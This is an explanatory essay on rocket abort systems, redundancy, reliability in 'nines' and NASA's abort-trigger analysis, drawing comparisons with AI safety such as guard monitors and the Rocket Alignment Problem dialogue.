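# Abort systems, redundancy and reliability testing in rocketry, and what transfers to AI

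## What is being compared, and what do engineers mean by reliability?

The propellant in a fuelled rocket holds enough chemical energy to destroy the rocket and everyone aboard. Since the first crewed flights of the 1960s, engineers have developed several ways to manage this danger. They fit crewed rockets with a launch abort system, which detects a failing rocket, pulls the crew capsule away and lands it safely. They duplicate parts whose failure would end the flight. They test engines, valves and whole vehicles before anyone flies on them, and they estimate the chance that a flight will end in disaster.

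People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often bring up these practices, some to recommend them and others to show how far AI developers are from being able to use them. They mostly have in mind large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to produce text of their own, and AI agents, which connect a language model to tools such as a browser or a command line so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. Rocket practices work under certain conditions, which are hard to state without a few engineering terms.

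### Reliability and safety

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, distinguishes reliability, which means performing an intended function, from safety, which means not causing unintended harm. It adds that a highly reliable system can be unsafe if its normal operation exposes people to something dangerous.

Suppose a rocket's engine fails a minute after liftoff, the abort system fires, and the capsule parachutes down with the crew unhurt. The rocket was unreliable because it never reached orbit, but the flight was safe for the crew. A rocket could also be reliable but unsafe, if it put every satellite where the customer wanted it but dropped a spent stage with leftover toxic propellant on a farming village each time it flew.

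In a column for Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software in dangerous systems for nearly forty years, describes confusing reliability with safety as a common and damaging mistake. She gives the example of a reliable gun, which is safe to fire in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, but not in a crowded shopping mall, even though it is just as reliable there. She argues that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings, so nobody can establish it by examining a component alone. Her rocket example is the software of the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's motion and orientation. It gave no trouble on the European Ariane 4, but reusing it on the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of the payload.

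AI researchers use "safety" more loosely than engineers of critical systems do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems and write as outsiders to AI, note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the AI community applies the word to a wide range of harms. In their own field, "safety" concerns harm that a system may do to its environment, while "security" concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. An aircraft engineer and an AI developer who agree that a product is safe may therefore mean different things.

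NASA distinguishes the two properties by counting loss of mission, in which the flight fails, separately from loss of crew, in which the people on board die. An abort system turns what would have been a loss of crew into a loss of mission, but it does not make the rocket more likely to reach orbit. NASA calls its certification of vehicles to carry people human rating. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) requires a human-rated system to control hazards with enough certainty for people to fly on it and to provide, as far as is practical, a way of recovering the crew from a hazardous situation.

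### Words for failure

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss. Propellant leaking near a hot surface is a hazard whether or not it catches fire. In hazard analysis, engineers search for such states in advance by working through the ways a system and its environment could combine to do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft whose nose pitches down without a command. Leveson stresses in Communications of the ACM that a hazard can arise even when every part works as its designer intended, and that a broken part can be harmless.

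Engineers call a part a single point of failure if its failure alone can make the whole system fail. In civil aviation, no single fault may cause a catastrophic condition in an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an egregious example of what happens when designers neglect this requirement. A flight-control function called MCAS acted on readings from one sensor, and the designers had not dealt with the likelihood or dangers of a fault in that sensor.

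The usual remedy is redundancy, which means having more parts than the job needs, so that some can fail without the whole failing. For example, a rocket may carry two flight computers where one would do. But a fire in the bay that houses both computers, or a mistake in a program that both run, disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Redundancy gives its full benefit only when failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the likelihood of another's. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against simply assuming independence. They have little doubt that a separately designed backup makes a system more reliable overall, but they find it very difficult to say by how much.

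Defence in depth is broader than redundancy. It means using several layers of protection, each meant to stop what the others miss. To protect an electronics bay from fire, engineers can remove flammable material, remove ignition sources and install an extinguisher. They then need to repeat the hazard analysis for each layer, because the extinguisher, for example, may itself fail or create a new hazard. On a crewed rocket, the abort system is a late layer, used when careful design, testing and backup parts have all failed to prevent an emergency.

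Many protective systems work by bringing a machine to a safe state, in which it can be left alone without causing harm. A train is usually safe when it is standing still with the brakes on. A rocket on the pad is in a safe state once its operators have shut down the engines and drained the tanks. There is no safe state in flight, because shutting down the engines leaves a vehicle full of propellant falling towards the ground, so an abort system is designed to save only the capsule.

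### Counting in nines

Engineers describe high reliability by counting nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. If *p* is the probability of failure, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*.

| Nines | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 99% | 1 time in 100 |
| Three | 99.9% | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Four | 99.99% | 1 time in 10,000 |
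| Five | 99.999% | 1 time in 100,000 |

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but eliminates nine out of every ten failures.

Large machines need parts with many nines because small chances of failure accumulate across the parts. If a rocket has a thousand parts that must all work, and each has three nines (99.9%) and fails independently of the rest, the rocket's chance of working is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For the rocket to have two nines (99%), each part needs five (99.999%). The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent on a long task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it completes a hundred-step task correctly about 37% of the time. An agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes will do better.

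A reliability figure given in nines, such as two nines for 99%, means little unless we know whether it is per launch, per hour of operation, or per occasion when the system is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby say a typical target for critical failure in an aircraft is a probability below one in a billion per hour, sustained for twenty hours, which comes to about one in fifty million over the whole period. Spaceflight is far less reliable. Before Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight in 2022, NASA put the chance of losing the Orion spacecraft at 1 in 125, according to the Colorado news station KRDO. That is slightly better than two nines for the mission. The figures measure different things, since Orion's covers a whole trip to the Moon and back, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of units. Airliners are much better examples of machines that seldom fail, but rockets are worth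 studying for how their engineers prepare for failure.

Even the 1 in 125 figure deserves some suspicion. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team for Artemis II, the crewed flight that followed, gave no estimate for that flight, and KRDO quotes him as saying of such estimates, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality." His rocket had flown only once. A 99% reliability calculated from a model of the vehicle is weaker evidence than one measured over hundreds of flights, and rocket programmes seldom have that many.

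Bloomfield and Rushby hold that moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of a critical system requires different development methods and a different kind of justification, not just more of the same effort.

### How an AI model differs

A rocket engineer can specify what each part must do. A valve, for example, must open at a given pressure, within so many milliseconds, at any temperature in a stated range, and a test can show whether it does. Developers of a large language model do not specify its parts in this way. They choose a general structure and a body of data, and a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits the data and any further feedback the developers supply. No drawing shows what each number does. Developers do publish long documents on how a model ought to behave, but these describe the behaviour they want from the whole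 model, not the design of its parts. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing at the end of 2024, think this removes the usual basis for confidence in software, which is an understanding of how it works in every circumstance. Testers instead treat the model as a sealed box, feeding it random inputs or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence. A further difficulty comes more from the generality of these models than from the learning. A flight computer goes into a known aircraft, but a language model may go into a tutoring program, a hospital or a chemical plant, so its developers cannot list the hazards of an environment they do not know.

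### Three uses of the comparison

People discussing AI use rocketry as a source of methods, as a warning and as a contrast, and they sometimes switch between these uses without noticing.

Bloomfield and Rushby represent the toolkit view well, although most of their cases come from aircraft and nuclear plants, whose safety practices overlap heavily with those of rocketry. They want AI developers to adopt the full discipline, from hazard analysis to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They do not trust the learned component, so they would add a guard, which is a simple, well-tested component that monitors the learned one and can block or replace its output.

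Some things must work the first time. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor package for a probe to the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat and radiation on the ground, but they would get no second try if it failed at the Sun. Byrnes expects the makers of very capable autonomous AI to be in the same position, though others dispute this. His colleagues also relied on an exact specification, and he doubts that anyone could write one for such an AI.

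The best-known use of rockets as a contrast is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem". Yudkowsky helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at the time did mainly mathematical work on how to direct a highly capable AI. The dialogue is set in a world that has aircraft and plans for rockets but has never discovered calculus or the laws of motion in space. Alfonso, a sceptic, supposes that a pilot will point the rocket at the Moon and steer as needed. Beth, who works at an institute for rocket mathematics, replies that nobody knows how to plot any path from the Earth to the Moon, and that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there. Her colleagues are trying to work out the angle and speed at which they would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that no one is going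 to fire rockets out of cannons. Beth replies that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball question easy, so it is alarming that her institute cannot answer it.

The dialogue is about missing theory, though readers who meet its title in an argument about engineering standards may take it for a plea for more reliable hardware. Beth says her work is not meant to raise the chance of success from 99% to 100%, because she thinks the chance is now roughly zero. Better engines and spare computers would not help a crew whose navigators lack the mathematics of orbits. Yudkowsky thinks that AI researchers lack something equally basic, and that MIRI's simplified mathematical puzzles correspond to the dialogue's cannonball problem. The dialogue explains well why a group worried about AI would work on such puzzles, but it offers hardly any evidence that AI is where rocketry would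 have been without Newton.

*An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a reply by a researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts the need for theory and adds engineering problems that the dialogue leaves out. The Moon programme also needed fuels powerful enough to lift a rocket and stable enough not to blow it up, which chemists found partly through theory and partly through very dangerous trials. It needed materials that could withstand temperatures from about −155 to 1,650 °C. Some of these problems were at least as hard as the mathematics. By 1930, more than two centuries after Newton published his mechanics, nobody had worked out in detail how to get a rocket to the Moon. The reply concludes that theoretical and engineering work are both reasonable bets for AI.

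MIRI's earlier essay on the rocket analogy, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, distinguishes three kinds of work. Target selection is the choice of a landing site. The theory of how to reach it corresponds to AI alignment, the study of how to direct a powerful AI system towards a specific goal. Safety engineering covers strong materials, life support and escape systems for the crew, as well as the AI measures that most resemble them, such as early warning systems and software that fails gracefully. MIRI calls safety engineering indispensable but puts its own effort into alignment. It also observes that some aerospace engineers spend their days on fail-safe mechanisms and backup life support, rather than leaving safety to a separate oversight committee.

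## How does a launch abort system save a crew?

A crew may need to abort while the rocket is on the pad, climbing through thick air, or nearly in orbit, and equipment that works well in one phase can be useless in another.

### The order of events

An abort starts when sensors detect that the rocket is failing. Soyuz, the Soviet and later Russian crew vehicle, originally monitored five conditions: loss of control, boosters separating too early, falling pressure in a combustion chamber, falling speed and loss of thrust. Hanson, Hill and Beard list these conditions in *Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control*, which draws on work for Ares I, a NASA rocket that never carried a crew. They point out that an abort system does not need to identify what broke. If a rocket is turning faster than a healthy one ever would, something has failed, and engineers can look for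 the cause after the crew has landed.

Either computers or the crew then decide whether to abort. On NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), which carries the Orion capsule, the rocket's computers can only recommend an abort. If the danger is immediate, Orion's computers act on the recommendation at once, as Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson explain in *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection*. If the rocket is flying steadily but will fall short of orbit, the crew receives a warning and chooses when to leave. On Gemini, NASA's two-seat capsule of the 1960s, the astronauts made every abort decision.

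The next step is to shut down the rocket's engines, where that is possible. Liquid-fuelled engines can stop on command, but a solid-fuel booster burns until its propellant is gone. A capsule with powerful escape motors can outrun a rocket that is still accelerating, but one without them has to wait for the engines to stop, or the rocket would hit it from behind.

Then the escape motors fire. On Soyuz, struts lock the crew's compartments to the fairing, the shell that shields the spacecraft from the air, and the motors pull the upper part of the fairing away with the crew inside. The motors burn for two to six seconds, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Emergency Escape Socket*. In an abort from the pad, they must lift the capsule 1 to 1.5 km, high enough for a parachute landing. Later versions account for the wind when choosing a path, so that the capsule lands well away from the launch site.

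Getting clear of the rocket is hard on the pad, where the abort motors must carry the capsule a long way from a standstill. It is also hard when the rocket is moving fast through dense air. Drag slows the capsule while the rocket may still be thrusting behind it, and a rocket that begins to tip at that speed soon breaks up.

Once clear, the capsule drops the equipment that carried it away and turns to the right attitude for landing, which is heat shield first after a high abort. Parachutes open, and on Soyuz small rockets soften the touchdown. Apollo's capsule could land safely only on water, so its planners provided for an extra engine burn to keep a late abort from ending on land. The crew must still be recovered after splashdown, and Hanson and colleagues count an abort as a failure if the crew dies because the recovery goes wrong.

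### Seats, towers and built-in motors

Vostok, the first crewed spacecraft, and later Gemini used ejection seats, an idea borrowed from military aircraft. *The Difficulties with Replacing Crew Launch Abort Systems with Designed Reliability* (Ryan, 2023) explains that a seat can save a crew during only a small part of the ascent. On the pad and in the first few seconds of flight, the crew is too low for a parachute to open fully, and later the force of the air can kill anyone who ejects. Soyuz's designers rejected seats in the early 1960s because a seat might not carry the crew far enough from a rocket exploding on the pad or protect them from falling debris. Gemini's crews would have used their seats only up to about 4,600 m. Above that, they would have shut down the engines and separated using the motors meant for leaving orbit. Voskhod, the Soviet capsule that followed Vostok, had no means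 of escape for the first 27 seconds, according to Drew Ex Machina's *A Brief History of Launch Aborts* (2014).

An escape tower is a solid-fuel rocket mounted above the capsule. Mercury and Apollo used one, as do Soyuz, China's Shenzhou and Orion. It protects the crew on the pad and in the dense lower atmosphere, where a rocket that loses control is most likely to break up and explode. The tower is heavy, so the rocket drops it as soon as the worst danger has passed. The original Soyuz kept its tower for about 160 seconds, and redesigns cut that to 123 seconds and then to about 115. If the crew has to abort once the tower is gone, the capsule separates in the ordinary way, with the engines off.

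On the early Soyuz, the crew had no immediate means of escape for a short time after the tower separated, while the fairing still enclosed the capsule. Engineers closed this gap on a later version, Soyuz T, by mounting two pairs of solid motors on the fairing.

Newer capsules, such as SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Boeing's Starliner, carry liquid-fuelled escape engines that push the capsule off the rocket. Crew Dragon keeps its engines all the way to orbit, so they are available throughout the ascent. The drawback is that the crew travels with the engines and their propellant for the whole flight, and a Crew Dragon exploded during a ground test of its abort engines in 2019.

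Even with good abort motors, a capsule that leaves its rocket high up but well short of orbital speed can fall back into the atmosphere so steeply that the deceleration kills the crew. Everyday Astronaut's *Why Starship won’t have an abort system… but should it???* reports that Starliner would have faced this danger over large parts of its ascent if its upper stage had used the standard single engine. Boeing and the rocket's maker chose a two-engine version, which could fly a path that allowed a safe abort throughout.

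### What happened in real aborts

Three Soyuz crews have survived launch aborts. In the table, the 1975 figures come from NASA's *45 Years Ago* and the 1983 figures from Evans's *'We Were Swearing!' Thirty Years Since Russia's Brush With Disaster*. The 2018 times come from Bergin's *Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation* (2018), and the load from The Space Review's *Risk, teamwork, and opportunity*.

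| Flight | When trouble struck | How the capsule got away | Peak load | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 18a, 5 April 1975 | 288 seconds after liftoff, at about 145 km | Ordinary separation | 21.3 g | 21 min 27 s |
| Soyuz T-10A, 26 September 1983 | On the pad, about 90 seconds before liftoff | Escape tower | 14–17 g | 5 min 13 s |
| Soyuz MS-10, 11 October 2018 | About 118 seconds after liftoff | Motors on the fairing | 6.7 g | 19 min 49 s |

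On Soyuz 18a, only half of the explosive devices between two stages fired, and the upper stage's engine lit with the spent stage still partly attached. The vehicle swung more than 10 degrees off course, and the automatic system shut the engine down four seconds after ignition, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz 18A* (2019). Hanson and colleagues list this flight as a use of the escape rocket, but NASA states clearly that the escape tower had already been jettisoned. Vasili Lazarev and Oleg Makarov fell back steeply and experienced several times the 3 to 4 g of a normal return. Their capsule landed on a snowy slope in Siberia and rolled towards a precipice until its parachute lines caught on vegetation. Although the abort had gone according to plan, Lazarev apparently had internal injuries, and he never flew in space again.

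In 1983 a fire nearly disabled a Soyuz rocket's escape tower before anyone could use it. A valve malfunctioned and fuel spilled around the base of the rocket. Evans writes that the valve failed to close, while Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz T-10A* (2019) says that it let nitrogen into a fuel pump, which spun too fast and broke. Within a minute the fuel was burning, and the flames cut the wires that carried the command to fire the tower. The crew, Vladimir Titov and Gennadi Strekalov, had no control in the capsule for firing it themselves.

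The only option left was a radio command. Two controllers, in separate rooms more than 30 km from the pad, each had to receive a code word from two senior officials, and then both had to press their buttons within five seconds of each other. The procedure took about ten seconds. Depending on the account, the rocket exploded or collapsed two to six seconds after the capsule left. Requiring two people guards against a mistaken firing, but here it used up most of the time the crew had. The crew survived because the radio link did not depend on the burned wires.

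Russian investigators traced the 2018 failure to a sensor damaged during assembly. The damage kept a valve shut on one of the four side boosters when it should have vented oxygen to push the booster away. The booster struck the core of the rocket and ruptured a tank. The rocket had jettisoned its escape tower seconds earlier, so the motors on the fairing moved the capsule instead. Two fired on one side and then two on the other, moving it sideways out of the rocket's path.

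Nick Hague, the American on board, remembered the time from separation to escape as a quarter of a second. Bergin's timeline puts nearly four seconds between the start of separation and the abort command, which is still very little time for a person to work out what is happening and act. Hague also said that nobody had tested this part of the system before. RussianSpaceWeb describes test flights of it during the development of Soyuz T, but these began at an altitude of only 2.5 km.

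Built-in abort motors have been used in one real emergency, on an uncrewed flight. In September 2022 a New Shepard rocket, which Blue Origin uses for short flights to the edge of space, failed during launch, and the motor under the capsule pushed the capsule clear for a parachute landing. SpaceX had tested Crew Dragon's engines in January 2020 by ordering an abort partway through an uncrewed launch. Boeing relied more on certifying the individual parts of its system. China tested an escape from the ground for its new Mengzhou capsule in June 2025. Such tests show that the equipment works when engineers choose the moment and the rocket has been working normally until then.

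### The escape system that fired by itself

Escape motors can endanger anyone nearby. On 14 December 1966, a Soviet team tried to launch an uncrewed Soyuz from Baikonur. At ignition, the rocket's diagnostic system found a fault in one of the side boosters and stopped the launch. The team put out the flames and powered down the rocket, and people returned to secure the pad. RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse* reports that about 27 minutes after the cancelled launch, the escape system fired and carried the capsule off the fully fuelled rocket.

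The cause was the rocket's gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep a fixed direction in space and so reveal any tilt. They had lost power but could keep spinning for as long as 40 minutes. The Earth's rotation carried the rocket with it, so the angle between the rocket and its gyroscopes grew until it passed the limit for an abort. Nikolai Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, gave that limit as seven degrees, and the Earth turns nearly that far in 27 minutes. The escape system still had power because its designers wanted it to protect a crew on the pad as well as in flight.

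The explosive charges that freed the capsule ignited coolant spilling from severed pipes, and pumps kept feeding the fire. It spread to the hydrogen peroxide in the part of the spacecraft left behind, then to the rocket's main tanks, but slowly enough for most people to run. One officer suffocated where he had taken shelter at the edge of the pad, and two conscripts who went to check the passages underneath died the next day. Everyday Astronaut reports only one death, but RussianSpaceWeb's account is much more detailed.

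Three days before the accident, a live test of the escape system had cut the same coolant pipes and started a fire. The test spacecraft had empty peroxide tanks and its pumps were not running, so the fire stayed small. The engineers thought the system was very unlikely to activate on the pad, and they had a launch deadline to meet, so they did not investigate further.

After the accident they arranged to disarm the system by remote control before any service equipment reconnected to the rocket. They also blocked the in-flight abort commands until the rocket had left the ground, fitted valves to seal broken coolant pipes, and planned to switch to a nonflammable coolant. Blocking the in-flight commands removed the fault that had killed three people, but it probably also made later crews depend more on controllers while still on the pad, as Titov and Strekalov did in 1983.

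### Flying without an abort system

NASA designed the Space Shuttle in the hope that, with enough margin in every part, it would be safer without a separate escape system. The first four flights had ejection seats, but later ones had nothing comparable. If a main engine failed, the crew would stay in the orbiter and return to the launch site, land across the Atlantic, circle the Earth once and land, or continue to orbit. In 1985, one crew reached orbit after losing an engine.

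All of these plans assumed that the Shuttle was still under control, and none could begin during the first two minutes or so, while the solid boosters were burning. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA later gave crews a pole to guide them clear of the wing if they had to parachute out, but they could use it only once the orbiter was gliding steadily. NASA rejected a detachable cabin as too heavy and complex, and the Shuttle flew until 2011 with no realistic way to escape early in the ascent.

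SpaceX revived the idea with Starship, a fully reusable rocket meant to carry as many as 100 people. Everyday Astronaut, writing around 2020, sets out the case for leaving out the abort system. Airliners became safe through an enormous amount of flying, and the distance they covered per accident grew about a thousandfold in less than a century. The world had made fewer than 6,000 orbital launches by then. If reusable rockets flew dozens of times a week, engineers could see which parts failed first and improve them. An escape system also adds parts that can fail, and crews rarely need it. By Everyday Astronaut's count, escape motors had saved two crews in about 320 flights, and one of those crews, on MS-10, might have survived with an engine shutdown and an ordinary separation. *Challenger*'s crew would probably have lived if it had had an escape system.

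Two flights in 320 is one in 160. Few people would board an airliner at those odds, so rarity is a weak argument here.

Ryan answers with the failure record of crewed rockets. He works for Lockheed Martin Space, and Lockheed Martin builds Orion, so he is not neutral, but anyone can check his counts. Three of 147 crewed Soyuz launches had ended in aborts, and two of the Shuttle's 135 launches had serious incidents connected with ascent. Those counts give reliabilities of 98.0% for Soyuz and 98.5% for the Shuttle, well below the 99.96% that a manufacturer calculated for the Atlas V. Ryan miscalculates the first two as about 99.97% and 99.99%, and takes some reassurance from the Atlas figure.

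The mistake carries over into Ryan's comparison with the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He calculates 15 failures per million hours of ascent for Soyuz and 53 for the Shuttle. But 147 Soyuz launches, at nine minutes each, total only about 22 hours of ascent. Three failures in that time is roughly one every seven hours, and the Shuttle's rate is about one every nine and a half hours. With the corrected figures, the gap between these rates and the airliner target is thousands of times wider than he describes.

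The gap is narrower per trip, but Soyuz crews still needed an abort about once in 49 launches, while an airliner that met its target would fail once in 100 million ten-hour flights. All three Soyuz crews that aborted survived, which supports Ryan's point that without an abort system, the death rate would have been much closer to the failure rate.

His figures show how much rockets would have to improve, but they don't refute the argument from frequent flight, because they come from vehicles that flew far less often than airliners. Before getting on a Starship, Everyday Astronaut would want at least a few dozen uncrewed flights, and more than ten Starship flights without a failure. Ten successful flights would prove little, because a rocket that fails one launch in twenty has about a 60% chance of completing ten in a row.

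Starship has a partial escape route. The crew rides in the upper stage, which has its own engines and might be able to fly away from a failing booster, although Everyday Astronaut estimates that it would barely have enough thrust to leave the pad. If the upper stage's own tanks burst, the crew would have no way to escape. SpaceX lost two Falcon 9 rockets to failures inside an upper-stage tank, and an early Starship prototype burst during a pressure test in 2019.

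## How do engineers decide when an abort should fire?

An abort trigger is a rule that determines from sensor data when the crew must leave the rocket. A false negative leaves the crew on a failing rocket, while a false positive ends the mission and exposes them to the dangers of an abort when the rocket is healthy. The Soyuz escape system that fired by itself in 1966 did so because of a false positive.

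Lo and colleagues describe how NASA chose the abort triggers for the SLS. They score each candidate by the probability per flight that it saves the crew, and compare that with how often it would end a mission by mistake.

### From failures to triggers

Engineers start by listing the ways a flight could fail. Each entry, or failure scenario, combines a type of failure with a phase of flight and an outcome. One example is a solid booster bursting soon after liftoff. NASA's risk analysts estimate the probability of each scenario from the probabilities of the component failures that could cause it.

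The same fault can call for different responses at different phases of flight. If one of the SLS's main-stage engines shuts down near the start of the ascent, the rocket will fall short of orbit, and the crew will have to abort later. If the engine shuts down halfway up, the rocket can usually still reach orbit without an abort. If two engines shut down, the crew must abort at once.

Engineers then work out which triggers would detect each scenario, and in what order. Some triggers detect a disaster directly, for example by measuring how far the rocket has turned from its intended direction. Others detect an earlier sign, such as abnormal pressure in a booster. Early signs give the crew more time, but Lo and colleagues say that engineers cannot yet detect all of them with certainty.

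A primary trigger is one that should detect a given failure scenario first. A secondary trigger backs it up by detecting a later effect of the same failure. For example, if the primary trigger misses the signs that an engine is about to explode, a secondary trigger that monitors the rocket's direction may still fire as the rocket tumbles, provided the flight computers survive the explosion. The crew will then have very little time to escape.

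### Warning time

The crew can't use all the time between a trigger firing and the rocket breaking up, because the computers need time to confirm the problem and order the abort, and the abort motor then needs time to build up thrust. *Launch Vehicle Failure Dynamics and Abort Triggering Analysis*, by Hanson, Hill and Beard, accounts for these delays. Its simulations of Ares I count an abort as successful only if the crew leaves before the rocket reaches a fatal limit, such as a structural load it cannot bear or a collision with the launch tower.

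For explosions on the SLS, a separate team used warning time to calculate abort effectiveness, the share of detected failures that the crew survives. The team modelled the blast wave, fireball and debris, and tabulated the capsule's chance of survival for each phase of flight and length of warning. Explosions generally produce more debris low in the atmosphere, and at very high altitude they produce so little that the capsule can often survive even if it hasn't moved clear.

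A solid booster that breaks loose also endangers the crew, because it keeps burning and may catch up with the capsule. To protect people on the ground, the SLS's boosters carry charges that destroy them if they come loose. If the charges go off when a booster is beside or ahead of the capsule, the fragments can hit the capsule. The engineers therefore had to account for both the delay before the charges fire and the head start the abort motor gives the capsule.

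### How many crews does a trigger save?

For a primary trigger, the calculation is a single multiplication:

crews saved per flight = *P* × *s* × (1 − *m*) × *e*

*P* is the probability of the scenario, *s* is the share of it that the trigger should detect first, *m* is the trigger's false negative rate, and *e* is the abort's effectiveness at the warning time the trigger gives. A secondary trigger covers only the cases that the primary triggers miss, so for a single backup, the total probability of those misses replaces *P* × *s*.

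NASA does not publish the real SLS figures, so Lo and colleagues use fictitious ones. In their example, a failure happens once in 100,000 flights. One primary trigger should detect 80% of failures and another the remaining 20%, but each misses 5% of the failures it should detect. The crew survives 90% of the aborts that the first trigger starts but only 40% of those from the second, which gives half a second less warning. A backup trigger detects 99% of the failures that the primary triggers miss, but because it fires later still, the crew survives only 10% of its aborts.

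The first trigger therefore saves 0.00001 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 6.84 × 10⁻⁶ crews per flight, or about seven in every million flights. The second saves 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. One equation in the paper misprints this as 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, but the total uses the right value. The backup adds 4.95 × 10⁻⁸. The table applies the same figures to 20,000 occurrences of the failure, so that every entry is a whole number.

| What detects the failure | Failures | Crews saved | Crews lost |
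|---|---|---|---|
| First primary trigger | 15,200 | 13,680 | 1,520 |
| Second primary trigger | 3,800 | 1,520 | 2,280 |
| Backup trigger | 990 | 99 | 891 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 20,000 | 15,299 | 4,701 |

The triggers save 76.5% of the crews. Of the 4,701 crews lost, 4,691 die because a trigger detects the failure too late. Late detection accounts for about 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ lost crews per flight, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁹ for missed detection.

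A backup that never missed anything would save one more crew in 20,000 failures. If the two primary triggers never missed, the share of crews saved would rise from 76.5% to 80%, because no case would have to wait for the slow backup. Giving the second trigger as much warning as the first, without changing any miss rates, would raise it to 86%. These results depend on invented inputs, but the inputs were chosen to reflect that backup triggers on real rockets tend to give crews less time to escape.

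### Making two measurements agree

A faulty sensor can produce the same readings as a failing rocket, so SLS triggers generally need two measurements, which the engineers call "detection" and "confirmation", before they recommend an abort.

Suppose each of two independent sensors gives a false alarm once in 1,000 flights and misses one real failure in 1,000. If both must agree to trigger an abort, false alarms fall to one in a million flights, but misses roughly double, to two in 1,000, because either sensor can now block the abort. The drop in false alarms depends on the sensors being independent, and Lo and colleagues note that common-cause failures usually account for most errors in redundant equipment.

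The SLS also checks whether sensor data are plausible before a trigger uses them. These checks can fail or discard a correct reading, so Melcher, Cruz and colleagues (*Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*) include them when they calculate limits on a trigger's false positive and false negative rates.

### Where to set the threshold

For a quantity that varies continuously, such as pressure or rate of turn, engineers have to choose the value that triggers an abort. No value perfectly separates healthy rockets from failing ones, because a healthy rocket in a strong gust may briefly turn faster than a failing one that has just begun to swing. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false aborts. Designers of any alarm face this tradeoff, including designers of alarms that monitor AI agents.

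On a rocket, a higher threshold often delays detection rather than preventing it, because a failing rocket usually turns faster and faster until it crosses the higher threshold too. The delay leaves the crew less warning time, which in the worked example mattered far more than missed failures. Where there is time to spare, engineers can raise the threshold to avoid false aborts with little added risk.

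Hanson and colleagues set abort thresholds for Ares I by simulating ascents in which nothing failed, with varied winds, seasons and vehicle behaviour. They wanted no more than about one false abort in a million flights. At first they calculated the thresholds by assuming that the readings followed a bell curve. When they reran the simulation with different random numbers, some healthy rockets triggered an abort even though each run contained only 2,000 flights, because extreme readings were much more common than a bell curve predicts.

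They then fitted a curve to only the highest 5% of readings. In the simple form they settled on, the threshold is

*x* = *μ* + *σ* ln(1/*p*)

where *μ* is the reading at which the top 5% begins, *σ* measures how slowly the readings thin out above it, and *p* is the permitted probability of a false abort. Cutting false aborts tenfold raises the threshold by 2.3*σ* each time, so each further nine of protection against them costs the same amount of extra turning before the alarm.

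A healthy rocket also has many chances to cross the threshold during an ascent. If readings stay closely correlated over about 600 metres of altitude, a 60 km climb contains roughly 100 separate chances. To keep the risk of a false abort over the whole climb to one in a million, *p* must be about one in 100 million for each chance.

This calculation still sometimes put the threshold below a reading from a healthy simulated rocket. The engineers raised it by judgement and added an allowance for gusts. The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends on the simulation, a curve extended far beyond its data, and educated guesses. Hanson and colleagues warn that an inaccurate simulation could cause false aborts in real flight. They want test flights to check the simulation before a crew depends on the triggers.

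Better measurements can sometimes ease the trade-off. A rocket may be swinging up and sideways, with neither movement large enough to set off its own alarm. The Ares engineers could detect this problem sooner by combining the two movements into one measure. When healthy and failing values overlap too much, Lo and colleagues suggest monitoring a different quantity or adding a second one to help tell them apart.

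Lo and colleagues describe the balance between false aborts and missed ones as a matter of continuing debate, and they do not say which error NASA should prefer. An SLS flight may cost up to a billion dollars, and an unnecessary abort could endanger the whole programme. Astronauts have so far accepted high risks, so NASA has not lowered abort thresholds far enough to make false aborts likely.

### When another trigger isn't worth adding

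Each added trigger can fire by mistake on any flight, but it can save a crew only on the rare flight that goes wrong. A false abort is usually safer than a real one because the rocket is stable when it starts, but it still ends the mission, and it can kill the crew if the abort motor or parachutes fail.

In principle, engineers could choose abort triggers one at a time, adding whichever candidate would save the most crews and then recalculating the value of the rest. Lo and colleagues would stop when the next trigger's added probability of saving a crew was close to its added probability of losing a mission to a false alarm.

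The backup in the worked example saves a crew about once in 20 million flights. If it also caused one false abort per million flights, NASA would lose about 20 missions for each crew saved, and the backup would fail the stopping rule. If only lives counted, the backup would be worth having as long as fewer than one in 20 false aborts killed the crew. The stopping rule is stricter because it gives a lost mission the same weight as a lost crew, which many people would dispute. A real backup would cover many scenarios and might pass even the stopping rule.

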